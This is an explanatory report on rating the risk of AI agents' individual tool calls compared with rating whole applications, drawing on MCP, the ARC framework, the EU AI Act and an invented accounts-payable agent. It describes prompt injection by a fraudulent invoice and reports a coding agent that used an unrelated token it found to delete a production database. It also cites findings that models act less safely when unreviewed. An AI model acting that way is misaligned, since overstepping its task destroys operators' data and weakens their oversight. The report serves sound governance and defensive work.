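# Rating the risk of an AI agent's individual actions, compared with rating the whole application

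## Tools, tool calls and the three things that can be rated

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by calling named functions known as tools. A tool might look up a database record, send an email or move money between bank accounts. Before an organisation deploys an agent, it can rate the agent's risk and use the rating to decide how much testing, monitoring and human supervision the agent needs.

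A risk rating can apply to the whole agent, to each of its tools, or to each tool call. Rating the whole agent gives a reviewer a single label to read and keep current. Ratings of individual actions are more detailed, but somebody has to assign them, turn them into rules, and correct them when the tools change.

Tools that change things, as opposed to reading them, now make up a large part of what agents use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by direct impact. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools modify something outside the agent, such as a file or an account balance. Just over half of the tools were perception tools and 36% were action tools. Developers favoured the action tools, though, whose share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over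 the period. (A download records an installation, and does not show that any agent later called the tool.)

### How a tool call works

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request, and ordinary software carries the request out. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes much the same cycle for OpenAI's models:

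1. The application sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema, which is a formal specification of the arguments it accepts. Arguments are the values passed in a call, such as an amount and an account number.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and supplies arguments for it.
3. The software around the model checks the call and either lets it through or stops it.
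4. The tool runs.
5. The application returns the result to the model, which then answers the user or proposes another call.

A tool call is one use of a tool, with particular arguments, at a particular moment. Step 3 is the last point at which anyone can prevent the call's effects. In Aalto University's course *Tools, Agents, and Workflow Automation*, the application is responsible for inspecting and validating the model's request at this step, before executing it. A single reply from the model can contain more than one tool call, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will.

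The organisation that deploys an agent does not always control step 3. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. When the model calls only these tools, it normally receives the results before the developer's application receives any response. The developer can still rate web search in advance and decide whether to switch it on, but cannot rate each search before it happens.

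### MCP servers and the tools they bundle

Developers can write tools for their own application or connect it to tools that others have published. The most widely used open standard for connecting applications to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which dates from November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools to agents. The MCP documentation lists servers for file systems, databases, calendars and the messaging service Slack as common examples.

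An application first asks the server for its list of tools. The server returns a definition of each tool, with its name, schema and usually a description. A definition may also include tool annotations, which label the tool's behaviour as, for example, read-only or destructive. When the model proposes a call, the application sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server, which returns a result.

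Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, requires servers to validate all inputs. Applications should show those inputs to the user before making the call, and should ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations". The specification does not list which operations are sensitive, so each developer has to decide, and in doing so is already rating actions by risk, even if nobody writes the ratings down.

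A server usually bundles tools with different effects because it covers one environment, and most environments can be both read and changed. A calendar server that lists meetings will generally create and delete them too. Stein's collection came from 19,388 servers, which averaged about nine tools each. Stein classified direct impact tool by tool because a single label for each server would have grouped tools that read an environment with tools that modify it.

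Applications also bundle different tools together. According to a Model Context Protocol blog post on tool annotations, people routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn, but even those can vary widely. Its introductory examples of what a tool might do include looking up the weather, reading a user's account details and issuing a refund.

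### An accounts-payable agent

Consider an invented company that uses an agent to process and pay its suppliers' invoices. Everything about the company and the agent is illustrative, including all figures. The agent has five tools:

| Tool | What it does | What a bad call could do |
|---|---|---|
| list_invoices | Returns unpaid invoices and their text | Reveal what the company buys and from whom |
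| get_bank_details | Returns a supplier's bank details from the company's records | Expose those details to someone with no right to them |
| initiate_payment | Sends money from the company's account to the account given in the call | Pay the wrong party or the wrong amount |
| send_email | Sends a message from the company's address | Pass confidential information to an outsider |
| browse_web | Opens and operates web pages | Almost anything that a website allows |

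The last of these, browse_web, is a general-purpose tool, meaning that its effect depends almost entirely on its arguments. The agent can use it to read a supplier's opening hours or to fill in and submit a form. The other four have a narrower range of effects, although an email can still do a lot of harm, depending on its recipient and text.

Suppose that the agent finds an unpaid invoice for £4,800 from a supplier called Harrow Packaging. The model calls get_bank_details, receives the supplier's account number and then proposes a payment. Here is the complete call in MCP's format, leaving out only the protocol version and client details that accompany every request:

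```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "initiate_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice_id": "INV-2043",
      "payee_name": "Harrow Packaging Ltd",
      "sort_code": "00-00-00",
      "account_number": "12345678",
      "amount": 4800.00,
      "currency": "GBP"
    }
  }
}
```

The protocol uses the first three lines inside the outer brackets to identify the message format, number the request and mark it as a tool call. The tool's name and the six arguments contain everything specific to the payment. Other formats differ mainly in the fields around the name and arguments. The example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, for instance, has an identifier, a tool name and a set of inputs. If the software allows the payment, the tool returns a result, such as a payment reference, and the model moves on to the next invoice.

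A check against the schema can confirm that the amount is a number and that the account number has eight digits, but not that the account belongs to Harrow Packaging. A call for £480,000, or one with a fraudster's account number in place of the supplier's, would also pass.

Tool design can narrow this gap before anyone assigns a rating. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Its example is a refund tool with no parameters, where the developer's code supplies the order number. The accounts-payable company could similarly have let the model pass only an invoice number and had its own software look up the account and the amount. Instead, the model supplies both, so two calls to initiate_payment can differ greatly in how much harm they could do.

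A wrong account number might come from a simple error by the model. It might also come from prompt injection, which is text planted in content that an agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a fraudster could send the company an invoice that says Harrow Packaging has changed banks and gives a new account number. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, and that developers may never fully remove this weakness. At worst, an attacker could do as much damage through prompt injection as with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends designing systems to limit the effects of a successful manipulation,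 in addition to filtering what the agent reads.

### Application ratings, tool ratings and call ratings

If the worst case depends on the tools, a reviewer needs to know what each tool can do, and sometimes what a given call is about to do. Three levels of rating are available, and they differ in what the rater can see:

| Rating | What it covers | What it takes as input | When someone or something makes it |
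|---|---|---|---|
| Application rating | A whole agent or product | Its purpose, tools, data, users and supervision | Before deployment, and again after significant changes |
| Tool rating | One tool, whatever its arguments | The tool's definition, and perhaps its code and permissions | When a developer adds or changes the tool |
| Call rating | One tool call | The tool, its arguments and the context | After the model proposes the call and before the tool runs |

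Tool ratings and call ratings together are action ratings.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the whole application. An organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the agent's autonomy, the reversibility of its actions, the sensitivity of its data and its authority to act. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the whole agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on other dimensions cannot offset a serious hazard. The organisation should repeat the assessment whenever the agent's capabilities, tooling or deployment context change.

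Tool ratings can rest on much less information. For *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026), annotators placed tools on a five-level scale after reading only each tool's name and description. Level 1 is for read-only tools with no side effects, level 3 for tools that access sensitive data or make persistent changes, and level 4 for tools that take irreversible actions. The annotators did not see the arguments passed in any call, so every call to a given tool gets the same level. On this scale, get_bank_details would be at level 3. If the company cannot recall a payment once the agent has sent it, initiate_payment would be at level 4, whether it sends £4,800 to a familiar supplier or £480,000 to a stranger.

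Only a call rating can distinguish those two payments, and nobody can assign one until the model proposes the arguments. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, treats each step of an agent's work as a tool paired with its arguments, and notes that a difference in a single argument can change the consequences. Younesi's software scores each call proposed by a small language model before the tool runs. It estimates the probability that the call is wrong from signals such as whether the arguments fit the schema and whether repeated attempts produce the same call. It requires more confidence before running a call that would change or destroy something. Doubtful calls get a second attempt or go to a stronger model. The software is meant to catch errors cheaply, and Younesi describes its risk tiers as research annotations that offer no formal guarantee of safety. The design does show that software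 can rate calls between steps 2 and 4 of the cycle without a person reviewing each one.

### What one label leaves out

A single risk label for the accounts-payable agent doesn't show that retrieving a supplier's bank details can expose data, or that initiating a payment can move money. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the agent is high-risk because full authority to execute transactions scores 3. If the company removes initiate_payment and has its staff make the payments, the agent can no longer send money directly. It remains high-risk, however, because it still reaches third-party systems through browse_web, which also scores 3. A reviewer who opened the scoring sheet would see the authority score fall, but the sheet scores the agent as a whole and would not link either score to a tool.

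Rating each tool separately can still give a misleading total if the ratings are then added up. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives a weight of 0.5 to tools that only read internal data and 5.0 to tools that make irreversible changes, such as wire transfers. If an agent's total score were the sum of these weights, ten internal lookup tools would contribute as much as one wire-transfer tool. The paper rejects simple addition for this kind of reason and uses a formula that limits how much the number of tools can affect the score.

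The same weights would also give get_bank_details 0.5, the lowest weight, because it only reads internal data. The annotators' rubric would put it in the middle of the five-level scale because the data is sensitive. Both ratings are reasonable, since the weights measure only what a tool can change, while the rubric also counts what it can reveal. But a company that adopted the weights would have no warning in its tool ratings that the agent could leak its suppliers' bank details.

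## What an application rating shows and what it hides

Two application ratings can put the same agent in different classes. The EU's AI Act would probably not treat the accounts-payable agent as high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the purposes the Act lists. The ARC framework treats it as high-risk because the agent can execute transactions. The results differ because the Act's test depends mainly on what a system is for, while ARC's depends on what an agent can do and how closely people supervise it.

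### The EU AI Act's high-risk test

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its obligations apply only to high-risk systems. Article 6 sets the test for which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how the Commission interprets that article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

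The provider of a system, usually the company that develops it, applies the test before putting the system on the market or into service. There are four steps:

1. The provider confirms that the product is an AI system as the Act defines the term. Most agents are, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*.
2. It checks whether the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. If so, and if the product needs a third-party safety assessment, the system is high-risk.
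3. It checks whether the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count.
4. If the system is high-risk only because of Annex III, the provider can look for an exemption in Article 6(3).

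The exemptions cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for a later assessment. They do not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

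The intended purpose is what the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the draft guidelines, a system marketed as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. The European Commission adds that excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

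An agent's tools are relevant only as evidence of what the agent is for. The draft says that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, so a provider cannot lower the class just by requiring a person to approve what the system does, although the degree of human involvement can help to show that an exemption applies. The accounts-payable company's agent would be in the same class under the Act whether staff approved every payment or none of them.

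The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the rules for regulated products a year later, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

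*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published comparison to the accounts-payable agent, in a table of nine common kinds of agent and the EU laws that apply to each. The table includes a finance agent that extracts data from invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payments. It is listed as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Only assessments of people count, so an agent that studies a corporate supplier's balance sheet would stay outside the high-risk class. An agent that can send £480,000 to a fraudster can therefore also fall outside that class.

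### How ARC reaches its tiers

An organisation that uses ARC first records the type of agent and its level of autonomy, from L1, where the user directs every action, to L5, where the user can only watch. It then scores the agent on the twelve dimensions. The table below gives illustrative scores for the accounts-payable agent under Liu and colleagues' rubric, assuming that staff can step in while the agent works and that the company cannot recall a payment.

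| Dimension | What scores 1 | What scores 3 | Example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 2: staff can step in |
| Decision scope | A single task | The whole enterprise | 2: one business function |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Continuous feedback loops | 2: a lookup leads to a payment |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Full authority to execute transactions | 3: makes payments |
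| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems | 3: operates outside websites |
| Blast radius | One user | The whole enterprise or the public | 2: the finance department |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 2: remembers within a session |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 3: cannot recall payments |
| Control authority | Controls no other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1: works alone |
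| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or critical data | 2: confidential bank details |
| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions | 2: sees many suppliers' details |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external paths | 3: email and the web |

The scores total 27 out of a possible 36 and average 2.25, but neither figure determines the tier. An agent is high-risk if it has any score of 3 or an autonomy level of L5. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if it has at least one score of 2, and low-risk if every score is 1.

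Liu and colleagues also use an average of 1.5 to separate low from medium risk, but this threshold has no effect under the rules as written. An agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score of 2 or 3, and a single 2 already makes it medium-risk. If we ignore the autonomy level, the highest score determines the tier.

This discards a lot of information. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 3¹² = 531,441 score sheets. One is low-risk, 4,095 are medium-risk, and the other 527,345, more than 99%, are high-risk. Real agents are not spread evenly over the possible sheets, but two agents rated high-risk can clearly have very different scores.

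In Liu and colleagues' illustrative profiles, the typical tool-using agent scores 25 points and is high-risk because it scores 3 on both system reach and data egress paths. They explain that calling outside services is a defining property of this type of agent. But if tool use alone is enough for the top tier, the tier cannot help a reviewer tell tool-using agents apart. An advisory system that answers questions from regulated data is also high-risk, despite an average score of only 1.42, and so is the profile that covers self-driving vehicles.

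The profile for agents that execute purchases and payments is rated only medium-risk, with 15 points and a score of 1 for action authority. Under the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, and a single 3 is enough to make an agent high-risk. Liu and colleagues say that the profiles are illustrative and that different users may score the same system differently. Still, one doubtful score can substantially change the controls an agent gets. High-risk agents get controls such as third-party validation, continuous monitoring and sometimes board approval, while medium-risk agents get controls such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring.

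The rule is deliberately strict because Liu and colleagues argue that flagging serious hazards early gives developers time to build safeguards. It makes sense for deciding which agents need close attention, but is less useful for deciding what to look at once an agent has been flagged. The framework also has a separate checklist with an entry for processing financial transactions, which affects the recommended controls but not the tier. Like the scores, that entry is not linked to any particular tool.

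### Which ten calls move money

Suppose that the accounts-payable agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, in these illustrative proportions:

| Tool | Calls per day | Share of calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| list_invoices | 880 | 88% |
| get_bank_details | 60 | 6% |
| send_email | 40 | 4% |
| browse_web | 10 | 1% |
| initiate_payment | 10 | 1% |

The label "high risk" applies to the agent on all 1,000 occasions. It does not say which ten calls move money.

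This matters when the company acts on the label. If an employee needed 30 seconds to check each call, checking all of them would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, while checking only the payments would take five minutes. The company could instead check a random sample of calls, but a sample of 50 would contain no payments about 60% of the time.

A list of tool ratings would let the company find the payments immediately. It would also show that the day's 40 emails and 10 web pages are worth checking, since each gives the agent a chance to send information outside the company. The company might check every payment, have software scan the emails for account numbers, and only log the invoice lookups. It could not make a plan like this from the application rating alone.

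The same problem arises when a company compares agents. Suppose it has a second agent, which answers employees' questions about their medical insurance and has no tools that can change anything. This agent would score 3 for data sensitivity because it handles regulated health data, so ARC would put it in the same tier as the accounts-payable agent. Someone who read only the two labels would have no reason to treat the agents differently, even though the accounts-payable agent needs controls on payments and the insurance agent needs controls on who can see which records.

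### An agent with harmless-looking calls and a high-risk purpose

Tool ratings can be just as misleading in the other direction. For example, a recruitment agent might have two tools: read_cv, which opens an application, and save_shortlist, which stores a ranked list of candidates for a recruiter. The agent cannot send, pay for or delete anything, and the recruiter can change the list at any time. Both tools would be at level 3 on the five-level scale from the previous section, one level below initiate_payment, because read_cv reads personal data and save_shortlist makes a persistent change.

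Call ratings would not help much either. The arguments of save_shortlist are an ordered list of names, and an order based on unfair criteria looks much like any other. Someone would have to compare the agent's rankings of many applicants to discover that it consistently puts older ones near the bottom.

This agent is high-risk under the AI Act because Annex III includes systems intended for the recruitment or selection of people. Nannini and colleagues write that an agent that screens CVs or ranks candidates is covered however its provider describes the technology. The exemptions are unlikely to apply. The European Commission says in its draft that a system that scores or ranks the material for a decision is doing more than a narrow procedural task. An agent that evaluates candidates from their personal data would also normally be profiling them, which rules out every exemption.

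The provider also cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the agent into parts. Where several components together influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. It explicitly applies this principle to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and its output does not materially influence the individual case.

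The Act's rating is right here because it depends on the people affected, whom a tool's definition doesn't describe. The same read_cv and save_shortlist tools could sort sample CVs for a software test, with identical code and permissions but no effect on anyone's career.

An application rating made before deployment still depends on assumptions about how the agent will behave. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is deployed and a fairly stable risk profile afterwards. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts. An improved version did substantially better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system, used for the same purpose, lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters,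 where it gave away a games console.

### Starting from an inventory of actions

Nannini and colleagues propose combining the two kinds of information. They argue that a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Identifying the agent's type of architecture is much less useful, because most agents share the same one.

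Their table of agents supports the argument. An agent that screens CVs and an agent that summarises meeting notes can use identical technology, yet the CV screener faces the full set of high-risk rules and the note summariser only a duty of transparency. The rules differ because the agents work in different areas, take different external actions and affect the rights of different people.

Other laws can apply besides the AI Act. An agent that handles personal data comes under the EU's data protection law. Using a payment gateway may trigger payment law, and publishing on online platforms may trigger the Digital Services Act. A provider that stopped after finding its agent was not high-risk under the AI Act could miss all three. Listing the agent's actions lets the provider check each one against the laws it might trigger.

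For the accounts-payable agent, the inventory entry for initiate_payment might record that it sends money through the company's bank, uses suppliers' account details, and affects the company and whoever should have been paid. The entry for the recruitment agent's save_shortlist would list job applicants as the people affected. A plain list of tools would leave out who is affected, which is the fact that made the recruitment agent high-risk.

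Nannini and colleagues also suggest arranging actions in a four-level hierarchy: the area of work, the business process, the type of decision and the individual action. An action would inherit risk information from the levels above it. Saving a file would then carry a higher risk in recruitment than in note-taking, without anyone rating each file separately.

Nannini and colleagues base the proposal on an analysis of legal texts and draft standards, and do not test whether providers who keep such inventories make fewer mistakes. The inventory also has to be complete to be useful, but nobody can list every possible action of an agent with a web browser or a command line. Any inventory goes out of date as the agent's tools change.

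### Precedents in payment law and on Android phones

Regulators and software companies were separating permissions by function long before AI agents became common. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015 and which the EU has since been working to replace, has a division that closely matches the one between get_bank_details and initiate_payment. It distinguishes two services that a firm can offer a bank's customers. An account information service reads their accounts, for example to show several balances in one app, and a payment initiation service starts payments from them.

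The directive regulates initiating payments more heavily than providing account information. A firm that only provides account information has to register with a regulator but is exempt from many of the usual requirements, including minimum capital. A firm that initiates payments needs full authorisation and at least €50,000 of initial capital. Both kinds of firm need insurance or a comparable guarantee against their liabilities. The Commission's 2023 proposals for replacing the directive keep the two services separate.

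The directive also has a rule for individual payments. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally link its authentication to a specific amount and payee, so a customer's approval of £4,800 for Harrow Packaging doesn't cover £480,000 for someone else. In this report's terms, the licensing rules resemble tool ratings, while the authentication rule works at the level of the tool call. The directive doesn't apply directly to a company's internal agent, because it regulates firms that provide payment services to others.

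Android, Google's operating system for phones, is a second precedent. Before version 6.0, released in 2015, an app requested all its permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or not install it. Since version 6.0, apps written for the newer system have had to request sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, location or contacts, while they are running. The user can refuse one and keep using the rest of the app. Android still grants lower-risk permissions, such as internet access, automatically at installation.

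Android's designers rated each permission in advance and used the rating to decide when to ask the user. A permission rating is close to a tool rating. A user who gives an app access to contacts normally allows every later use, whether the app looks up one phone number or copies the whole address book. Android 11 added an option to grant access to the camera, microphone or location only once.

Both precedents show that rating by function is practical on a large scale, but not how much harm it prevents. Payment services and phone permissions also come from fairly short, fixed lists, which agents' actions often don't.

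### The database deletion of April 2026

With a single call in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database.

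On Friday 24 April, PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent had a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It searched for a way to do this and found an API token (a string of characters that gives software access to an account) in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a volumeDelete command. The volume held the production database, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

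Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and writes that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest access available, covering everything in the account across all its workspaces. Both first-hand reports agree that the token allowed far more than Crane needed it to do.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and says a project token could be restricted to a single environment. If so, a token restricted to staging should have prevented the deletion. But Abdelwahab describes no ordinary token that could be limited to managing domains, which is what Crane needed. Only a login system for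 third-party apps offered permissions that detailed. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious.

An application rating would probably not have exposed the problem. Coding agents are not high-risk under the AI Act unless they serve one of its listed purposes. ARC would work better if the assessor had the right facts, since its extension for coding assistants normally puts agents with access to production systems in the high tier and agents that edit files and need approval in the medium tier. But PocketOS had set the agent to work in staging and did not know that the token gave access to production, so an assessor relying on the company's description could easily have chosen too low a tier.

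A reviewer working from a list of the agent's tools could have missed it too. The agent sent the volumeDelete command as an ordinary web request, not through a tool of that name, and a general-purpose tool that can send one such request can send almost any other. Railway also offers an MCP server with a fixed set of tools, but a fixed set limits an agent only if it cannot find another route, and this agent found one in a stray file. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong. To rate the agent correctly, a reviewer would have needed to know which credentials it could reach and what each one allowed.

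Railway recovered the data within days, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. Until then, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no booking records for the people arriving to collect cars.

Before the incident, users could restore a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through Railway's website, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. An agent with the same token could still send the same command, but the company would have two days to undo it.

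## The properties that make one action riskier than another

Railway made deletions through its API less dangerous by adding a 48-hour delay that made them reversible. Reversibility is one of seven properties that help explain why one action is riskier than another. The properties relate to different kinds of harm, so an action that is safe by one measure can be dangerous by another.

### The CAISI and NIST taxonomies

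There is no standard list of such properties. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held a workshop on how to classify agents' tools, with about 140 experts. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, lists seven approaches that participants proposed:

- functionality: what the tool lets an agent do
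- access patterns: whether the tool reaches external resources and can write to them
- risk: how severe the possible harm is, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether its effects linger
- reliability: whether the tool works, and whether a given model can use it consistently
- modality: the form in which the agent uses the tool, such as text or commands to a robot
- monitoring: how easily people can observe the tool's effects
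- autonomy: how much discretion the agent has in using the tool

The participants did not agree on one approach, and some suggested combining several. NIST points out that some of these approaches depend on more than the tool itself. For example, a tool's risk varies with where an organisation deploys it.

NIST presents two taxonomies based on these ideas. One sorts tools by function into perception, reasoning and action, and divides these groups into eleven types. Stein later used the same three groups. Perception has only one type, sensors, which covers everything from an internal database to an internet search. Action has seven, including running code, logging in to accounts and making phone calls. Both list_invoices and get_bank_details are sensors under this taxonomy. The browse_web tool belongs in two groups, because it can search the internet and operate websites.

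The other taxonomy combines a tool's permissions with its environment:

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Answering questions from a set of documents | Using one application | Coding in a trusted repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a topic on the web | Operating a browser | Operating a whole computer |

Write access is constrained when a tool allows only certain changes, or when developers have restricted a tool, such as code execution, that could otherwise do almost anything. Stein's census adapted this to distinguish constrained environments, such as a single platform's API, from unconstrained ones, such as the open web.

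Whether an environment is trusted is not always obvious. The list_invoices tool reads the company's own database, but suppliers wrote the text of the invoices, and a fraudster's invoice could contain a prompt injection. Neither taxonomy records how sensitive the data is, so retrieving a supplier's bank details counts the same as looking up office opening hours.

### Seven properties and the harm each one tracks

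Most rating schemes start with whether an action reads or changes something. This distinction captures the risk of damage to whatever the action changes, such as a lost record or an emptied bank account. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk. The first factor it names is read or write access, followed by reversibility, the account permissions required and financial impact.

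The less reversible an action is, the longer its damage lasts. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the previous state in full, the person or system responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

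Restoring a backup can also do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, and then someone made a legitimate edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in every trial. In another experiment, they closed a browser tab with an unsaved draft and then reopened it. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor didn't come back in any of the three. An action's name, such as "close tab", therefore often doesn't show whether anyone can undo it.

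The more sensitive the data, the more harm can result if the wrong person learns it. An action can cause this harm without changing anything, and restoring a backup won't undo it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats access to sensitive data as a separate risk factor. The risk is higher if the agent can store the data in memory across sessions.

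The amount at stake consists of several quantities. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intensity of the harm, the number of people or things the action directly touches, how vulnerable they are, and how far other systems depend on them. An email with a minor error, sent to every supplier, touches many people but causes low-intensity harm, whereas a £480,000 payment to one fraudster touches few but causes high-intensity harm.

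Shang and colleagues also separate reversibility from oversight, which is the chance to stop an action before it takes effect. They rewrote recorded agent tasks to change one factor at a time and tested 20 models on the rewritten tasks. When they removed the chance to review an action before it ran, the models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely. A company therefore can't count on an agent to take more care when nobody is checking its work.

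Contact with outside parties creates risk because money and data can leave the company permanently, and malicious instructions can enter it through prompt injection. IMDA lists access to external systems both as a factor that makes harm more severe and as one that makes it more likely.

An action is idempotent, or safe to repeat, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Retrying an action that isn't idempotent can cause harm. Suppose initiate_payment sends £4,800 to Harrow Packaging, but the connection fails before the agent receives the payment reference. If the agent tries again, the supplier gets £9,600. The company could prevent this by having the tool refuse a second payment for the same invoice_id.

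Being safe to repeat is different from being harmless. Nuxt, a framework for building websites, publishes suggested labels for common kinds of tools. In its labels, deleting a record is destructive but safe to repeat, because the second deletion does nothing. Creating a record is not destructive, but each repetition adds another record.

The last property is how far an action's arguments determine its effect. It affects how much a reviewer can learn from a tool's rating, but doesn't correspond to a separate kind of harm. Every call to get_bank_details does much the same thing, so one rating describes them all fairly well. A rating for a general-purpose tool such as browse_web is a much poorer guide to any one call, because the effect depends more on the arguments.

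The company might rate its five tools as follows. All the ratings are illustrative.

| Property | list_invoices | get_bank_details | initiate_payment | send_email | browse_web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or changes | Reads | Reads | Changes | Changes | Either |
| Can be undone | Yes, unless data leaks | Yes, unless data leaks | No | No | Depends on the page |
| Data sensitivity | Medium | High | Low: returns only a reference | Depends on the text | Depends on the page |
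| Amount at stake | Low | Medium | High | Medium | Up to high |
| Outside parties | Suppliers' text comes in | None | Money goes out | Text goes out | Both directions |
| Safe to repeat | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on the page |
| Influence of arguments | Small | Small | Large | Large | Almost total |

The get_bank_details tool is safer than initiate_payment on most rows of the table but riskier on data sensitivity. Anyone who reduces the table to one rating per tool has to decide how much weight to give data sensitivity.

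### Flags, scales and labels

Separate yes/no flags preserve more of the table's information than a single rating does. MCP's tool annotations include flags for whether a tool is read-only, destructive, safe to repeat and connected to the outside world. A deletion, for example, can be marked as both destructive and safe to repeat. The flags don't show degree, so a tool that can send £48 and one that can send £480,000 would have the same flags. They also don't rank tools, so a developer still needs a rule for which combinations of flags require approval.

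An ordered scale makes that rule easy to write. Waghmare and Sufi's has five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing
- R1: the previous state can be restored exactly
- R2: a further action can make up for the effect at a known, limited cost
- R3: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort
- R4: the effect is irreversible

If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. A company could require approval for any action rated R2 or higher. But the class alone does not distinguish publishing a confidential document from destroying a database, since both are R4.

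To see how much the form of a rating matters, Waghmare and Sufi converted the MCP flags of 481 tools to their scale and compared the results with the classes they had assigned directly. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The conversion never produced R2, because the flags cannot express compensation. If a company required approval for R2 and above, 41 tools would need it under the flags but not under the assigned classes, and the reverse would be true for 20.

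These differences don't show which rating was right. The assigned classes were AI-assisted drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched the drafts.

A scale can also combine several properties. IMDA describes how Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored each type of IT support ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The company's agent handles 60% of tickets without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not handle the remaining 10%.

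Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission modifications in the highest. But granting an access request usually means changing someone's permissions, so the company must have some other way to tell the two apart. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access in R3. Someone given access by mistake may read confidential files before anyone revokes it.

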